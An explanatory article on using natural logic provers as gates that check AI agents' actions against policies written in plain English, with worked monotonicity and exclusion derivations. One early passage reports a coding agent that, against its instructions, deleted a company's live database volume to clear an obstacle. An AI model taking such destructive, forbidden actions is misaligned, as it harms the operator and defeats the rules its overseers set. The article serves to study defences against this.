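# Can natural logic verify that AI actions satisfy rules written in plain language?

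## The question, and what natural logic is

Natural logic is a family of inference systems whose rules work directly on the wording and grammar of ordinary sentences. For example, a natural logic can derive "every crow can sing" from "every bird can sing" by replacing "bird" with the narrower noun "crow," without translating either sentence into a formula. Philosophers and linguists developed such systems to explain everyday reasoning, and computational linguists later turned them into programs. Companies now let AI systems act on their behalf under rules in plain English, and natural logic might help check those actions. If a program could derive from a rule's wording that a planned action breaks it, the company would have a check that a person could read step by step.

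### Agents, rules and gates

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its requests. The model receives a context (the user's request, the conversation so far, and standing instructions from the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent). It produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "send email" with a recipient and an attachment. Operators usually write their policies in ordinary prose. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the prevailing practice is to paste the policy into the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads first, and leave compliance to the agent.

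In April 2026 that arrangement failed at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. It hit an obstacle and, by the founder's account in the AI Incident Database, decided on its own to clear it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live customer database. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that there was no confirmation request before the deletion and that an outage of more than 30 hours followed, though PocketOS later got the data back. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible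 commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

Checking one command against one rule is easy, but deployed systems have many rules. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) estimated how many. The base system prompt of Claude Opus 4.7 runs to 3,685 words, and the total can pass 15,000 once an agent's surrounding software adds tool descriptions, memories and project notes. They broke about 115 words of the prompt into six yes-or-no checks, and at that rate the whole prompt would yield hundreds. For MyCity, New York City's advice chatbot for small businesses, they had a language model list the 141 legal frameworks that apply and count the provisions in a random sample of 30. The average was about 15, or some 2,100 provisions in all. These estimates extrapolate from small samples, and models did much of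 the counting, so only the order of magnitude can be trusted. Pitis and colleagues also cite a 2024 test in which models followed more than 90% of their instructions when they had one, and fewer than 60% when they had six. Newer models may well do better, although the agent in the PocketOS deletion, which they also cite, was a recent one.

This is why there is interest in a gate, a check that runs before an action and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. *PolicyGuard* (2026) contains a working example. A second language model receives the name and arguments of the proposed tool call, the policy for that tool and the conversation history. It goes through a checklist of requirements and returns PASS or BLOCK. A BLOCK includes a short message telling the agent what to do instead. This second model is a learned judge, a neural model that outputs a verdict without a proof. A natural logic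 gate would replace it with a prover, a program that searches for a derivation and returns the steps along with its verdict.

Suppose a company has the rule "No agent may send customer records to an outside company". Its agent proposes a tool call that emails the March invoices to a firm called Acme. An action description, an English sentence stating what the call would do, might read "The agent emails the March invoices to Acme". A person who knows that the invoices are customer records and that Acme is an outside company sees the conflict immediately. A keyword filter would miss it because the two sentences share only the words "agent" and "to".

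### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Natural language inference is the task of deciding what follows from a piece of text. Researchers commonly sort pairs of sentences into three classes. A pair is an entailment if the second sentence must be true whenever the first is, a contradiction if the second cannot be true when the first is, and neutral if the second could be either true or false when the first is true. In *An extended model of natural logic*, MacCartney and Manning (2009) write entailment as *p* ⊨ *h* and contradiction as *p* ⊨ ¬*h*, where *p* is the first sentence and *h* is the second. Neither holds for a neutral pair.

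MacCartney's *Natural Language Inference* (2009) gives examples from FraCaS, a suite of 346 test problems that a research consortium wrote in the 1990s. "At most ten commissioners spend time at home" entails "At most ten commissioners spend a lot of time at home". "No delegate finished the report" contradicts "Some delegate finished the report on time". "Either Smith, Jones or Anderson signed the contract" neither entails nor contradicts "Jones signed the contract".

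Like the Acme case, the pair about the delegates consists of a sentence beginning with "no" and a particular event that it rules out. A gate for prohibitions therefore looks for contradictions. But a rule still stands when someone breaks it, so "No agent may send" does not strictly contradict "The agent sends". The prover has to compare the action with a world in which everyone obeys the rules, where no agent sends customer records to an outside company.

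Authors differ in how strict they make the word "must" in these definitions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) separates formal entailment, which depends on sentence form alone, from semantic entailment, which also draws on what the words mean. It criticizes a still looser practice, "entailment by democracy", in which a conclusion counts as following if enough people would accept it. MacCartney's opening example is loose in this way. An ordinary reader would infer from "Several airlines polled saw costs grow more than expected" that some companies in the poll reported cost increases, but an airline can see its costs rise without reporting it. Such looseness does little harm in a search engine, but a gate that used the same standard would sometimes block an agent for something its action only suggests.

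Natural logic is meant for the semantic sort. Its steps are strict, but they start from facts about words, such as that a crow is a bird. In the Acme case, someone has to supply the fact that an invoice is a customer record.

### Working on the wording instead of a formula

The linguist George Lakoff defined natural logic, in words that MacCartney repeats, as "a logic whose vehicle of inference is natural language". The usual alternative is to translate both sentences into first-order logic, the standard formal language of predicates and quantifiers, and hand the formulas to a theorem prover. Van Benthem (2007), in *A Brief History of Natural Logic*, sets the two side by side with an old textbook inference: all horses are animals, so all horse tails are animal tails. In first-order logic it becomes

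$$\forall x\,(Hx \to Ax)\;\models\;\forall x\,\big((Tx \land \exists y\,(Hy \land Rxy)) \to (Tx \land \exists y\,(Ay \land Rxy))\big)$$

where *H* stands for being a horse, *A* for being an animal, *T* for being a tail and *R* for the relation between a tail and its owner. Natural logic gets there with one replacement. In "tail of a horse" the word "horse" stands in a position where a broader word preserves truth, so "animal" may take its place.

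For the company's rule, a translator would write something like

$$\neg\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\,\big(\mathit{Agent}(x) \land \mathit{Record}(y) \land \mathit{Outside}(z) \land \mathit{Send}(x,y,z)\big)$$

and a second formula for the email, plus axioms stating that emailing is sending, that the March invoices are customer records and that Acme is an outside company. Natural logic needs those background facts just as much. It saves the translation step, and it leaves a more readable trail: *MonaLog* (2019), which introduces a small prover of this kind, describes its proofs as expressible in ordinary language.

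That saving is worth more when translation is less reliable. MacCartney recounts that around 2005, Bos and Markert ran a state-of-the-art semantic interpreter on a public set of inference problems and found formal proofs for fewer than 4% of them. A quarter of those proofs were wrong. Language models have since made translation far easier, so that figure is no longer a strong argument for avoiding it. The difficulty now is keeping the translation faithful to the original text. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) lists mistakes that models still make, including wrong quantifiers, dropped negations and clauses with no basis in the text. It also cites human audits of translation datasets in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. For example, "Every student read a book" may or may not mean that they all read the same book. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026)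 adds that a single bad clause can stop the translation of a whole problem from running.

Ambiguity is a problem for natural logic too. In van Benthem's sentence "No mortal man can slay every dragon", whether "dragon" can be replaced with a broader word or a narrower one depends on which reading is intended. He finds that five of the seven words behave the same way on both readings, so a fair number of inferences can be made without choosing between them. He also says that the method needs a grammatical analysis of the sentence and is "definitely not carefree surface analysis". He suggests that reasoning probably shifts to first-order logic where it has to keep explicit track of many objects and their relations.

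Aristotle's syllogisms were rules for inferring one ordinary sentence from another, and Mohist logicians in China, in the fifth century BC by van Benthem's dating, observed that to ride a white horse is to ride a horse. Medieval scholastics extended the idea to sentences of any complexity, and Leibniz worked in the same tradition before nineteenth-century formal logic displaced it. Lakoff gave it the name "natural logic" in 1970. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, van Benthem and Víctor Sánchez Valencia built proof systems that mark each phrase according to whether a broader or a narrower one may replace it (Icard and Moss, 2014, *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*). Their monotonicity calculus explains why "Nobody can enter without a valid passport" entails "Nobody can enter without a passport". But it cannot express that two things exclude each other, so it cannot get from "Stimpy is a cat"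 to "Stimpy is not a poodle". MacCartney and Manning added exclusion in 2009. A gate can use replacements alone to get from the company's rule to "No agent emails the March invoices to Acme", but it needs exclusion to recognise that this sentence and the action description cannot both be true.

### What a proof would verify

Suppose a prover reports that the Acme email contradicts the rule and prints its steps. Natural logic directly addresses only whether the proof is valid. An operator might also take the report to verify that the two sentences describe the rule and the action correctly, or that the email's real effects would break the rule, but these are separate claims. Each step in the proof is a replacement that a stated inference rule allows, and a second program or a patient reader can recheck it. The result still depends on the grammatical analysis and the facts about words that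 the prover started from.

The proof does not check whether the sentences are correct. The agent may have attached the whole customer database under the file name "March invoices", or the author of the rule may never have thought of the firm's own contractors as outside companies. In either case the derivation is valid, but the gate may give the wrong answer. Other methods have the same problem. Canoğlu and Qara state that their theorem prover certifies entailment only relative to the formulas that a language model generated, and the neural verifier of Pitis and colleagues checks only the questions that someone has translated the rules into. Natural logic reduces this problem for the rule, which can enter the check more or less as the operator wrote it, but not for the action, because a tool call arrives as code and something has to translate it into English.

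An accurate description of a command can still leave out its real effects. The PocketOS agent ran a command that identified a volume by a string of characters and told Railway to delete it. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway kept the backups inside that same volume, so the command destroyed both. "The agent deletes a storage volume" would have described the command accurately. Comparing that sentence with a rule that forbids deleting storage gives a contradiction, but comparing it with a rule that forbids deleting backups gives neutral. To catch the second violation, whoever wrote the description would have had to know that the volume held the backups and mention them.

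### Scoring a gate

Precision is the share of a gate's blocks that are correct, and recall is the share of actual violations that it blocks. If 20 of 1,000 proposed actions break a rule and the gate blocks 16 actions, 12 of which break the rule, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. The gate lets eight violations through, yet its accuracy is 98.8%, so accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare.

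Coverage is the share of cases on which a system reaches a verdict instead of abstaining or answering "neutral" by default. The checker that Clark and Katz built for translations abstains when its search is incomplete or it can't handle a sentence's grammar. When the checker was used to filter formulas for a reasoning system, the system was 100% accurate on the problems it answered, but that figure excludes the problems it didn't answer. If a prover in a gate answers "neutral" whenever it finds no proof, a conflict it missed looks the same as no conflict, and the operator has to decide whether "neutral" means allow, block or ask a person.

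No published system appears to gate an agent's actions with a natural logic prover. Searches of arXiv and the wider web in December 2026 found only related systems: learned judges like the one in PolicyGuard, and formal translations such as *PL-Guard* (2026), which pairs a plain-language policy with a hand-written program in the probabilistic logic language ProbLog. The evidence is therefore indirect, and consists of natural logic provers' scores on inference datasets, experiments that join such provers to neural models, and tests of other kinds of gate. How well a dataset score predicts a gate's performance depends on how closely policies resemble the dataset, and the resemblance can be slight. MacCartney notes that the two sentences of a FraCaS problem are usually quite similar, whereas the company's rule and the Acme email share two words.

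## How replacing one phrase with another yields an entailment

The rule "No agent may send customer records to an outside company" covers every kind of agent, every way of sending and every kind of customer record, though none of these special cases appears in its wording. A reader infers them from the word "no". The monotonicity calculus supports similar inferences. It records how each word affects the phrases it combines with and uses that record to determine which replacements keep a sentence true. Icard and Moss gave the calculus a precise form in 2014.

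### Monotone and antitone functions

The calculus starts from preorders, which are sets with a relation ≤ that is reflexive (*a* ≤ *a* for every *a*) and transitive (if *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, then *a* ≤ *c*). The real numbers form a preorder under the usual "less than or equal to". Nouns also form one if *a* ≤ *b* means that every *a* is a *b*, as in invoice ≤ customer record. Verbs work the same way (email ≤ send), and between whole sentences ≤ means "entails".

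A function *f* from one preorder to another is monotone if it preserves the order and antitone if it reverses it:

$$\text{monotone: } a \le b \;\Rightarrow\; f(a) \le f(b) \qquad\qquad \text{antitone: } a \le b \;\Rightarrow\; f(b) \le f(a)$$

In arithmetic, 7 + *x* is monotone and −*x* is antitone. The absolute value |*x*| is neither, because as *x* increases, |*x*| falls until *x* reaches zero and then rises.

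Icard and Moss treat a determiner such as "every" as a function that takes a noun and then a verb phrase. "Every" is antitone in the noun, so "Every agent emailed a client" entails "Every support agent emailed a client". It is monotone in the verb phrase, so the same sentence entails "Every agent contacted a client". Other determiners can behave differently in each position. In the table, + means monotone, − means antitone and · means neither.

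| Determiner | Noun | Verb phrase |
|---|---|---|
| every | − | + |
| some | + | + |
| no | − | − |
| not every | + | − |
| most | · | + |
| exactly *n* | · | · |
| at least *n* | + | + |
| at most *n* | − | − |

Prohibitions and upper limits have a minus in both columns, so they carry over to every narrower case. A requirement such as "Every agent must email a receipt" also applies to support agents, but replacing its verb phrase yields only weaker duties, such as "Every agent must send a receipt". A rule with "exactly two" allows no replacement in either place. If exactly two managers signed a contract, it does not follow that exactly two senior managers signed it, or that exactly two managers read it.

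### Marking a whole sentence

A phrase often sits inside several functions at once. To find its polarity, the calculus composes their marks with this table:

| ∘ | + | − | · |
|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | − | · |
| **−** | − | + | · |
| **·** | · | · | · |

The table multiplies signs, with · as zero. Two reversals therefore cancel, and if a phrase sits inside even one function that is neither monotone nor antitone, the table can't be used to determine whether replacing that phrase with a more general or more specific one yields an entailment.

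The marking algorithm, which van Benthem first proposed in 1986, runs over the sentence's parse tree from the root to the words:

1. Label the root, which is the whole sentence, with +.
2. Wherever a function phrase combines with an argument phrase, give the function the label ℓ of the node that they form together.
3. Give the argument the label *m* ∘ ℓ, where *m* is the function's own mark for that argument.
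4. Repeat down to the single words.

The company's rule splits first into "no agent" and "may send customer records to an outside company". "No agent" is the function and inherits the +. The verb phrase is its argument, and since "no" is antitone there, it gets − ∘ + = −. Inside "no agent", the word "no" keeps the + and "agent" gets −. Within the verb phrase "may", "send", "to" and "an" all preserve order, so each passes the minus down unchanged:

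No⁺ agent⁻ may⁻ send⁻ customer records⁻ to⁻ an⁻ outside company⁻

Everything after "no" is antitone. A prover may therefore replace any of those phrases with a more specific one.

### From the rule to the Acme email

The calculus has five inference rules. In the notation below, *t*[*u*] is an expression that contains *u* in a given position, *t*[*v*] is the same expression with *v* in that position, and the superscript gives the position's polarity.

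$$\text{(Refl)}\;\; t \le t \qquad\qquad \text{(Trans)}\;\; \frac{t \le u \quad\; u \le v}{t \le v}$$

$$\text{(Mono)}\;\; \frac{u \le v}{t[u^{+}] \le t[v]} \qquad \text{(Anti)}\;\; \frac{u \le v}{t[v] \le t[u^{-}]} \qquad \text{(Point)}\;\; \frac{s \le t}{s(u) \le t(u)}$$

Mono and Anti make the replacements. Point (short for "pointwise") applies two comparable functions to the same argument. For example, "no" ≤ "at most one", so the company's rule also entails that at most one agent may send customer records to an outside company. Trans chains the steps.

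A prover needs four lexical relations to get from the rule to the Acme case. The first is support agent ≤ agent. Anti turns it into "no agent" ≤ "no support agent", and Point attaches the same verb phrase to both sides, which gives a relation between two full sentences. The other three steps apply Anti directly to phrases within the sentence.

| Lexical relation | Sentence reached |
|---|---|
| (the rule) | No agent may send customer records to an outside company |
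| support agent ≤ agent | No support agent may send customer records to an outside company |
| email ≤ send | No support agent may email customer records to an outside company |
| invoices ≤ customer records | No support agent may email invoices to an outside company |
| Acme ≤ an outside company | No support agent may email invoices to Acme |

Applying Trans three times then shows that the first sentence entails the last. In *Natural Language Inference with Monotonicity*, Hu, Chen and Moss built a prover on this method, and the order of the replacements does not affect its result.

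Grammar alone supplies the first relation. In *Order-Based Inference in Natural Logic*, Fyodorov, Winter and Francez call a modifier restrictive if adding it always narrows the phrase. For example, a tall student is a student, and anything very tall is tall. Hu and colleagues' prover generates such relations for the adjectives, prepositional phrases, relative clauses and adverbs in a problem. Some modifiers break the pattern, since a fake invoice is not an invoice. In *A (Mostly) Symbolic System for Monotonic Inference with Unscoped Episodic Logical Forms*, Kim, Juvekar and colleagues therefore check adjectives against a list of known exceptions. The relations about emailing, invoices and Acme have to come from a dictionary, a database or a person.

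The step to "Acme" also needs a small addition to the calculus, because Acme is a name and not a kind of company. Icard and Moss give a parallel case. If Pat plays the clarinet, then anyone who likes all clarinetists must like Pat, but their rules cannot derive this. Hu and colleagues get around this by converting any sentence of the form "Acme is an outside company" into two relations:

$$\text{every outside company} \;\le\; \text{Acme} \;\le\; \text{some outside company}$$

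Anything true of every outside company is true of Acme, and anything true of Acme is true of some outside company. The derivation above uses the second relation. A prover would need the first to derive, for example, "The agent must notify Acme" from "The agent must notify every outside company".

### Two reversals

Suppose the company softens its rule to "No agent may send customer records to an outside company without written approval". The word "without" is antitone. Anyone who acts with no approval also acts without written approval, so "without approval" ≤ "without written approval". *An Automatic Monotonicity Annotation Tool Based on CCG Trees* (Hu and Moss, 2020) describes a lexicon in which "without" reverses the direction of entailment for the phrase that follows it but not for the verb phrase it modifies.

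"Written approval" therefore sits under two reversals, one from "without" and one from "no". Its polarity is − ∘ − = +, and a broader phrase may replace it:

1. written approval ≤ approval, because "written" is restrictive.
2. without approval ≤ without written approval, by Anti.
3. "No agent may send customer records to an outside company without written approval" ≤ "No agent may send customer records to an outside company without approval", by Anti again.

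So the rule forbids sending the records without any approval, as it should. The converse fails, because an agent that sends them with only a manager's spoken approval complies with a rule that requires approval but breaks one that requires written approval. The other phrases keep their minus, so the prover can broaden "written approval" and narrow "customer records" in the same sentence to get "No agent may email invoices to Acme without approval".

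The earlier inference about entering without a valid passport depends on the same two reversals. A third reversal flips the direction back. *Monotonicity Marking from Universal Dependency Trees* (Chen and Gao, 2021) gives the example "No student refused to dance without shoes". The words "no", "refused" and "without" each contribute a minus, so "shoes" ends up negative and "red shoes" could replace it. The algorithm correctly counts the reversals in sentences like this, where people lose count.

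### What the soundness and completeness results cover

A proof system is sound if everything it derives is true in all the interpretations under consideration. Icard and Moss state that the monotonicity calculus is sound, so if the starting relations hold and each word has the profile assigned to it, no sequence of the five rules leads from a truth to a falsehood. This is the more important guarantee for a gate, because any false conclusion must then come from faulty inputs.

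Completeness is the converse: whatever holds in all those interpretations, the rules can derive. This turned out to be harder. In 2014 Icard and Moss had proved it only in special cases. A short paper by Icard and Moss, *A Complete Calculus of Monotone and Antitone Higher-Order Functions*, states a theorem for interpretations built from ordinary functions, at the price of two further rules and an assumption that any two elements of a basic ordered set have some element above both and some element below both. One of the further rules covers an antitone function *f* and a monotone function *g* with *f* ≤ *g*. It concludes that *f*(*a*) ≤ *g*(*b*) for any *a* and *b* at all. To see why, take an element *c* below both *a* and *b*:

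$$f(a) \;\le\; f(c) \;\le\; g(c) \;\le\; g(b)$$

The first step holds because *f* is antitone, the second because *f* ≤ *g*, and the third because *g* is monotone. Without the assumption, such a *c* may not exist.

In *A Completeness Result for Inequational Reasoning in a Full Higher-Order Setting*, Moss and Icard (2022) gave a detailed proof of such a result, again with extra rules and the same assumption. They believe that the five basic rules are complete without that assumption but have no proof. They also showed that completeness fails when the language contains variables.

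Even a perfect completeness theorem would cover less than its name suggests. The interpretations treat "no" as some function that is antitone in both places, without fixing which one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover inferences that depend on the particular meaning of "no", "every" or "not". Icard and Moss point out that their calculus can't derive "someone does not cry" from "not everyone cries". The theorem doesn't cover exclusion between sentences either.

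Both theorems concern typed terms. A typed term is an expression whose grouping is already settled and in which every word has a type that records what it combines with and how. For "no" the type is

$$\textit{no} : p \xrightarrow{\,-\,} (p \xrightarrow{\,-\,} t)$$

where *p* is a property, such as being an agent, and *t* is a truth value. An English sentence arrives with no grouping and no types. A parser has to supply the grouping, and if it groups the words wrongly, the calculus will reason soundly from the wrong term.

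### Marking sentences automatically

Categorial grammar suits the marking algorithm because it gives each word a category that specifies what the word combines with and what results, which already provides the division into functions and arguments that the algorithm needs. Hu and Moss (2018), in *Polarity Computations in Flexible Categorial Grammar*, built a marker called ccg2mono that works on parses in Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), a widely used variety. Its first pass goes from the words up to the sentence and works out the mark on each function, starting from a lexicon in which Hu and Moss entered the profiles of words like "every" by hand. The second pass goes back down and assigns the polarities. Hu and Moss proved that the polarities are right whenever the input tree is right and the words have the assumed meanings. Completeness is also an open question for this algorithm.

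Chen and Gao's marker, Udep2Mono, uses dependency parses, which link each word to the word it depends on and label the link ("subject", "determiner" and so on). The program converts these links into a binary tree and goes through it, applying one rule for each kind of link, plus special rules for words such as "no" and "refuse". Dependency parsers have more training data than CCG parsers and handle more kinds of text, including emails and reviews.

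Chen and Gao compared the two markers, along with the older one in Stanford's NatLog system, on 56 English sentences that Hu and Moss had written and marked by hand.

| Marker | Type of parse | Words marked correctly | Sentences with every word correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatLog | dependency | 69.9% | 28.0% |
| ccg2mono | CCG | 76.0% | 44.6% |
| Udep2Mono | dependency | 96.5% | 87.5% |

The sentence column matters more for a gate, because one wrong mark is enough to allow a false step. The word scores also make the weaker systems look better than they are, because marking every word + was right 51% of the time in the earlier evaluation by Hu and Moss. Udep2Mono's sentence score of 87.5% means it made a mistake in seven of the 56 sentences. The sample is small and deliberately hard, and none of the examples printed in the two papers reads like a company policy. Parsers have probably improved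 since 2021, so the figures are better evidence of where markers fail than of how often they would fail now.

Several of the failures involve words that are common in policies. All three systems had trouble with numbers, since "two" can mean at least two, at most two or exactly two. "Attach two receipts" sets a minimum and "Agents may issue two refunds a day" sets a maximum, but the grammar doesn't distinguish them. Hu and Moss found that ccg2mono always read "any" as "some". That works in "No agent may send any invoice" but not in "Any refund needs approval", where "any" means "every" and "refund" should be negative. Ccg2mono also had difficulty with "except for". NatLog's marker had a worse problem for prohibitions. Hu and colleagues report that it marked "walks" positive in "No man walks".

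Other errors begin in the parse. In the 2020 evaluation, which used 55 sentences, the CCG parser produced wrong trees for 11 and Stanford's dependency parser for nine. Hu and Moss describe one systematic mistake, in which the parser attaches a relative clause at the wrong level:

- Correct: (no (dog who chased a cat)) died
- Parser's output: ((no dog) (who chased a cat)) died

In the correct tree for "No dog who chased a cat died", "cat" is inside the noun phrase that "no" reverses, so it is negative. The parser instead attaches "who chased a cat" to the whole phrase "no dog", where "no" doesn't reverse it, so "cat" is positive. A prover could then replace "cat" with "animal" and conclude that no dog who chased an animal died, although a dog that chased a squirrel may well have died. Hu and Moss corrected such trees by hand before marking polarity.

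A similar mistake could affect the company's softened rule. If a parser attached "without written approval" to the whole sentence instead of the verb phrase, only one reversal would apply and "written approval" would become negative. The prover could then narrow it to "the director's written approval", and the gate would block an agent who had written approval from anyone else. The prover would also be unable to replace "written approval" with "approval", which is a valid step. Some misplaced phrases don't cause these errors. If the parser attached the words to "company", as though the company were the one lacking approval, "written approval" would still be in the scope of both "without" and "no" and would stay positive.

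Some sentences, like van Benthem's about slaying every dragon, have two correct trees. In "No agent may email every customer", "customer" is positive if the rule bans mass mailings and negative if it bans emailing any customer at all. Hu and Moss's marker receives a single parse, so it marks only one reading. Kim and colleagues generate the possible readings and choose the one that best matches NatLog's marks, so the choice depends on how accurate those marks are.

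Modal verbs can also lead to wrong marks. Hu and colleagues had to correct one by hand in a sentence about people who "can travel freely within Europe". People who can travel freely within Europe can also do so within France, so "can" reverses the usual direction of entailment for "within". Permissions such as "Agents may share records within the company" can be read the same way.

Moss (2025), in the talk *Natural Logic*, said that the marker Udep2Mono performs better than ccg2mono, but that dependency grammar has no connection to formal semantics, so nobody can prove that Udep2Mono's marks are sound in the way they can for ccg2mono. An operator who chose Udep2Mono would rely on test scores for the marks, though a theorem would still cover the steps that follow.

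For a gate, though, most of this checking could happen in advance. Hu and colleagues' prover marks only the premises, because it compares the sentence under test with sentences it has already derived from them. In a gate, the premises would be the rules. A company writes a rule once and applies it to thousands of actions, so a person could check the rule's tree and marks before it goes into use and correct the parser's errors, such as marking "approval" − instead of +.

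## How a rule and an action are shown to conflict

Written as a statement, the company's rule is "No agent sends customer records to an outside company". The monotonicity calculus can derive "No agent emails the March invoices to Acme" from this rule, but it can't represent the contradiction between that sentence and the action description, "The agent emails the March invoices to Acme". It can determine only that neither sentence entails the other.

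The calculus would give the same answer for a harmless action such as "The agent books a meeting room". In MacCartney's examples, "X is a cat" excludes "X is a dog", while "X is a hippo" leaves open whether X is hungry. A system limited to containment puts both pairs of sentences in the same class.

### Seven relations

MacCartney and Manning represent the meanings of words and sentences as sets. "Invoice" stands for the set of all invoices, and a sentence for the set of possible situations in which it is true. Two sets *x* and *y* divide the universe *U* into four regions: what lies in both, only in *x*, only in *y*, or in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible relations. Nine of these arise only when one of the sets is empty or contains everything. MacCartney and Manning leave out these nine because phrases like "round square cupola" are rare in everyday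 speech, and they keep the other seven.

| Relation | Symbol | Definition | Example | Verdict for two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equivalence | ≡ | *x* = *y* | couch, sofa | entailment |
| forward entailment | ⊏ | *x* ⊂ *y* | crow, bird | entailment |
| reverse entailment | ⊐ | *x* ⊃ *y* | European, French | neutral |
| negation | ⋏ | *x* ∩ *y* = ∅ and *x* ∪ *y* = *U* | human, nonhuman | contradiction |
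| alternation | ∣ | *x* ∩ *y* = ∅ and *x* ∪ *y* ≠ *U* | cat, dog | contradiction |
| cover | ⌣ | *x* ∩ *y* ≠ ∅ and *x* ∪ *y* = *U* | animal, nonhuman | neutral |
| independence | # | all other cases | hungry, hippo | neutral |

Two sentences related by negation or alternation can't both be true. Under alternation they can both be false, but under negation exactly one is true. Under cover, at least one of the sentences is true, and both may be. Few pairs of ordinary words are related this way, though Icard and Moss give "more than five" and "fewer than eight" as an example. Cover matters mainly because it appears in the intermediate steps of derivations.

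Each edit in a derivation replaces, inserts or deletes a phrase. A replacement has whatever relation holds between the old phrase and the new one. Inserting a modifier normally narrows a phrase (⊐) and deleting one widens it (⊏), while inserting or deleting "not" gives negation. Replacing "no" with "some" also gives negation, and replacing "no" with "every" gives alternation. Alternation here assumes that the noun applies to something, because on a day with no refunds, a logician would accept both "No refund is late" and "Every refund is late".

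### What the surrounding words do to a relation

Projection uses the relation between two phrases to determine the relation between two sentences that are identical except for those phrases. In the table, the column gives the relation between the phrases, and the cell gives the relation between the longer expressions that contain them.

| Surrounding word | ≡ | ⊏ | ⊐ | ⋏ | ∣ | ⌣ | # |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
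| not | ≡ | ⊐ | ⊏ | ⋏ | ⌣ | ∣ | # |
| some (noun or verb phrase) | ≡ | ⊏ | ⊐ | ⌣ | # | ⌣ | # |
| no (noun or verb phrase) | ≡ | ⊐ | ⊏ | ∣ | # | ∣ | # |
| every (noun) | ≡ | ⊐ | ⊏ | ∣ | # | ∣ | # |
| every (verb phrase) | ≡ | ⊏ | ⊐ | ∣ | ∣ | # | # |

The columns for ⊏ and ⊐ repeat the monotonicity profiles, in which "no" swaps the two relations and "some" leaves them unchanged. The exclusion columns are new. "Approved" and "rejected" exclude each other, and so do "Every request is approved" and "Every request is rejected", provided there are requests. But "Some request is approved" is compatible with "Some request is rejected". "No request is approved" is also compatible with "No request is rejected", since all the requests may be pending.

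Most verbs also fail to preserve exclusion between their objects. Acme and a rival firm are different companies, so their names stand in alternation, but an agent can email both. Some verbs allow only one object at a time and therefore preserve the exclusion. MacCartney and Manning give the example of "is married to a German" and "is married to an Italian". They point out that sorting verbs this way may take knowledge of the world. A gate that wrongly put "emails" in the same class as "is married to" would find a conflict between "The agent emails the client" and "The agent emails the supplier", and block an agent from emailing both.

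### Joining the steps

Each edit relates one sentence to the next, and a join combines those relations into one between the first sentence and the last. If *R* holds between *x* and *y*, and *S* between *y* and *z*, the join collects every pair (*x*, *z*) that some *y* could link in this way:

$$R \bowtie S \;=\; \{(x,z) : \exists y\,\big((x,y)\in R \,\land\, (y,z)\in S\big)\}$$

MacCartney computed the joins by brute force. Three sets divide the universe into eight regions, each either empty or not, so a short program can check all 2⁸ = 256 combinations. In the table, each row is the relation so far and each column is the relation that the next edit adds. Where a cell has several symbols, any of those relations could hold.

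| ⋈ | ≡ | ⊏ | ⊐ | ⋏ | ∣ | ⌣ | # |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **≡** | ≡ | ⊏ | ⊐ | ⋏ | ∣ | ⌣ | # |
| **⊏** | ⊏ | ⊏ | ≡ ⊏ ⊐ ∣ # | ∣ | ∣ | ⊏ ⋏ ∣ ⌣ # | ⊏ ∣ # |
| **⊐** | ⊐ | ≡ ⊏ ⊐ ⌣ # | ⊐ | ⌣ | ⊐ ⋏ ∣ ⌣ # | ⌣ | ⊐ ⌣ # |
| **⋏** | ⋏ | ⌣ | ∣ | ≡ | ⊐ | ⊏ | # |
| **∣** | ∣ | ⊏ ⋏ ∣ ⌣ # | ∣ | ⊏ | ≡ ⊏ ⊐ ∣ # | ⊏ | ⊏ ∣ # |
| **⌣** | ⌣ | ⌣ | ⊐ ⋏ ∣ ⌣ # | ⊐ | ⊐ | ≡ ⊏ ⊐ ⌣ # | ⊐ ⌣ # |
| **#** | # | ⊏ ⌣ # | ⊐ ∣ # | # | ⊐ ∣ # | ⊏ ⌣ # | all seven |

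The inference from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle", which the older calculus could not make, now takes three edits. Replacing "cat" with "dog" gives alternation. Inserting "not" gives negation, and joining the two relations gives forward entailment (∣ ⋈ ⋏ is ⊏), so "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a dog". Replacing "dog" with "poodle" narrows the noun, but "not" reverses the direction, so this edit adds another ⊏ and "Stimpy is a cat" also entails "Stimpy is not a poodle". *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (2022) uses the same seven relations and the same joining step.

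### The Acme email

A checker can now turn the rule into the action description in five edits. The third column gives the relation between each sentence and the one before it, after projection. The last column gives the relation between the rule and each sentence.

| Edit | Sentence reached | Step | Relation to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (the rule) | No agent sends customer records to an outside company | | |
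| no → some | Some agent sends customer records to an outside company | ⋏ | ⋏ |
| customer records → the March invoices | Some agent sends the March invoices to an outside company | ⊐ | ∣ |
| sends → emails | Some agent emails the March invoices to an outside company | ⊐ | ∣ |
| an outside company → Acme | Some agent emails the March invoices to Acme | ⊐ | ∣ |
| some agent → the agent | The agent emails the March invoices to Acme | ⊐ | ∣ |

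After the first edit, exactly one of the two sentences is true, because either no agent sends customer records to an outside company or some agent does. Narrowing the records to the March invoices weakens this relation to alternation (∣). The rule and the new sentence still can't both be true, but both would be false if an agent sent only the April invoices. The remaining edits also narrow the sentence, so the relation stays ∣, because ∣ ⋈ ⊐ is always ∣. The rule and the action description therefore can't both be true, and the gate can block the email and print the table as its reason.

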